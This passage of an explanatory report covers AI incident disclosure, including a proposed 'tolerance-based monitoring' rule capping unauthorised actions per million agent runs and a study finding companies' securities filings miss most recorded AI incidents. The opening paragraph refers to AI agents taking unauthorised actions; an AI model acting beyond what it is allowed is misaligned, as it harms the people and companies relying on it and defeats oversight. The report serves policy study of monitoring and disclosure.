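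The researchers propose "tolerance-based monitoring", an approach taken from financial services. A regulator might, for example, set a limit of one unauthorised action per million agent runs and require companies to report whenever they exceed it. This rule would force companies to measure their exposure, which no current law does. It would also give them a reason to monitor less, unless the regulator set a minimum for monitoring coverage. Ten selected cases can reveal blind spots in the current laws, but not the share of all incidents those laws would miss.

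Company filings provide a larger test of what mandatory disclosure captures. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 publicly recorded AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. The study included filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. Half of those incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose in either period.

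The share missing from filings depends on how finely the types of risk are divided. It was 50% with the researchers' 24 types, 42% with seven broader categories, and 26% if a mention of any AI harm counted. A missing risk type doesn't mean that a company broke the law, since a harm can be serious for the people affected but unimportant to investors. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on.

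Disclosing a type of risk is also much easier than reporting an incident. The share of companies in the S&P 500 index that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but much of the wording in these disclosures is generic. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, so a count based on those reports would include fewer than 40.
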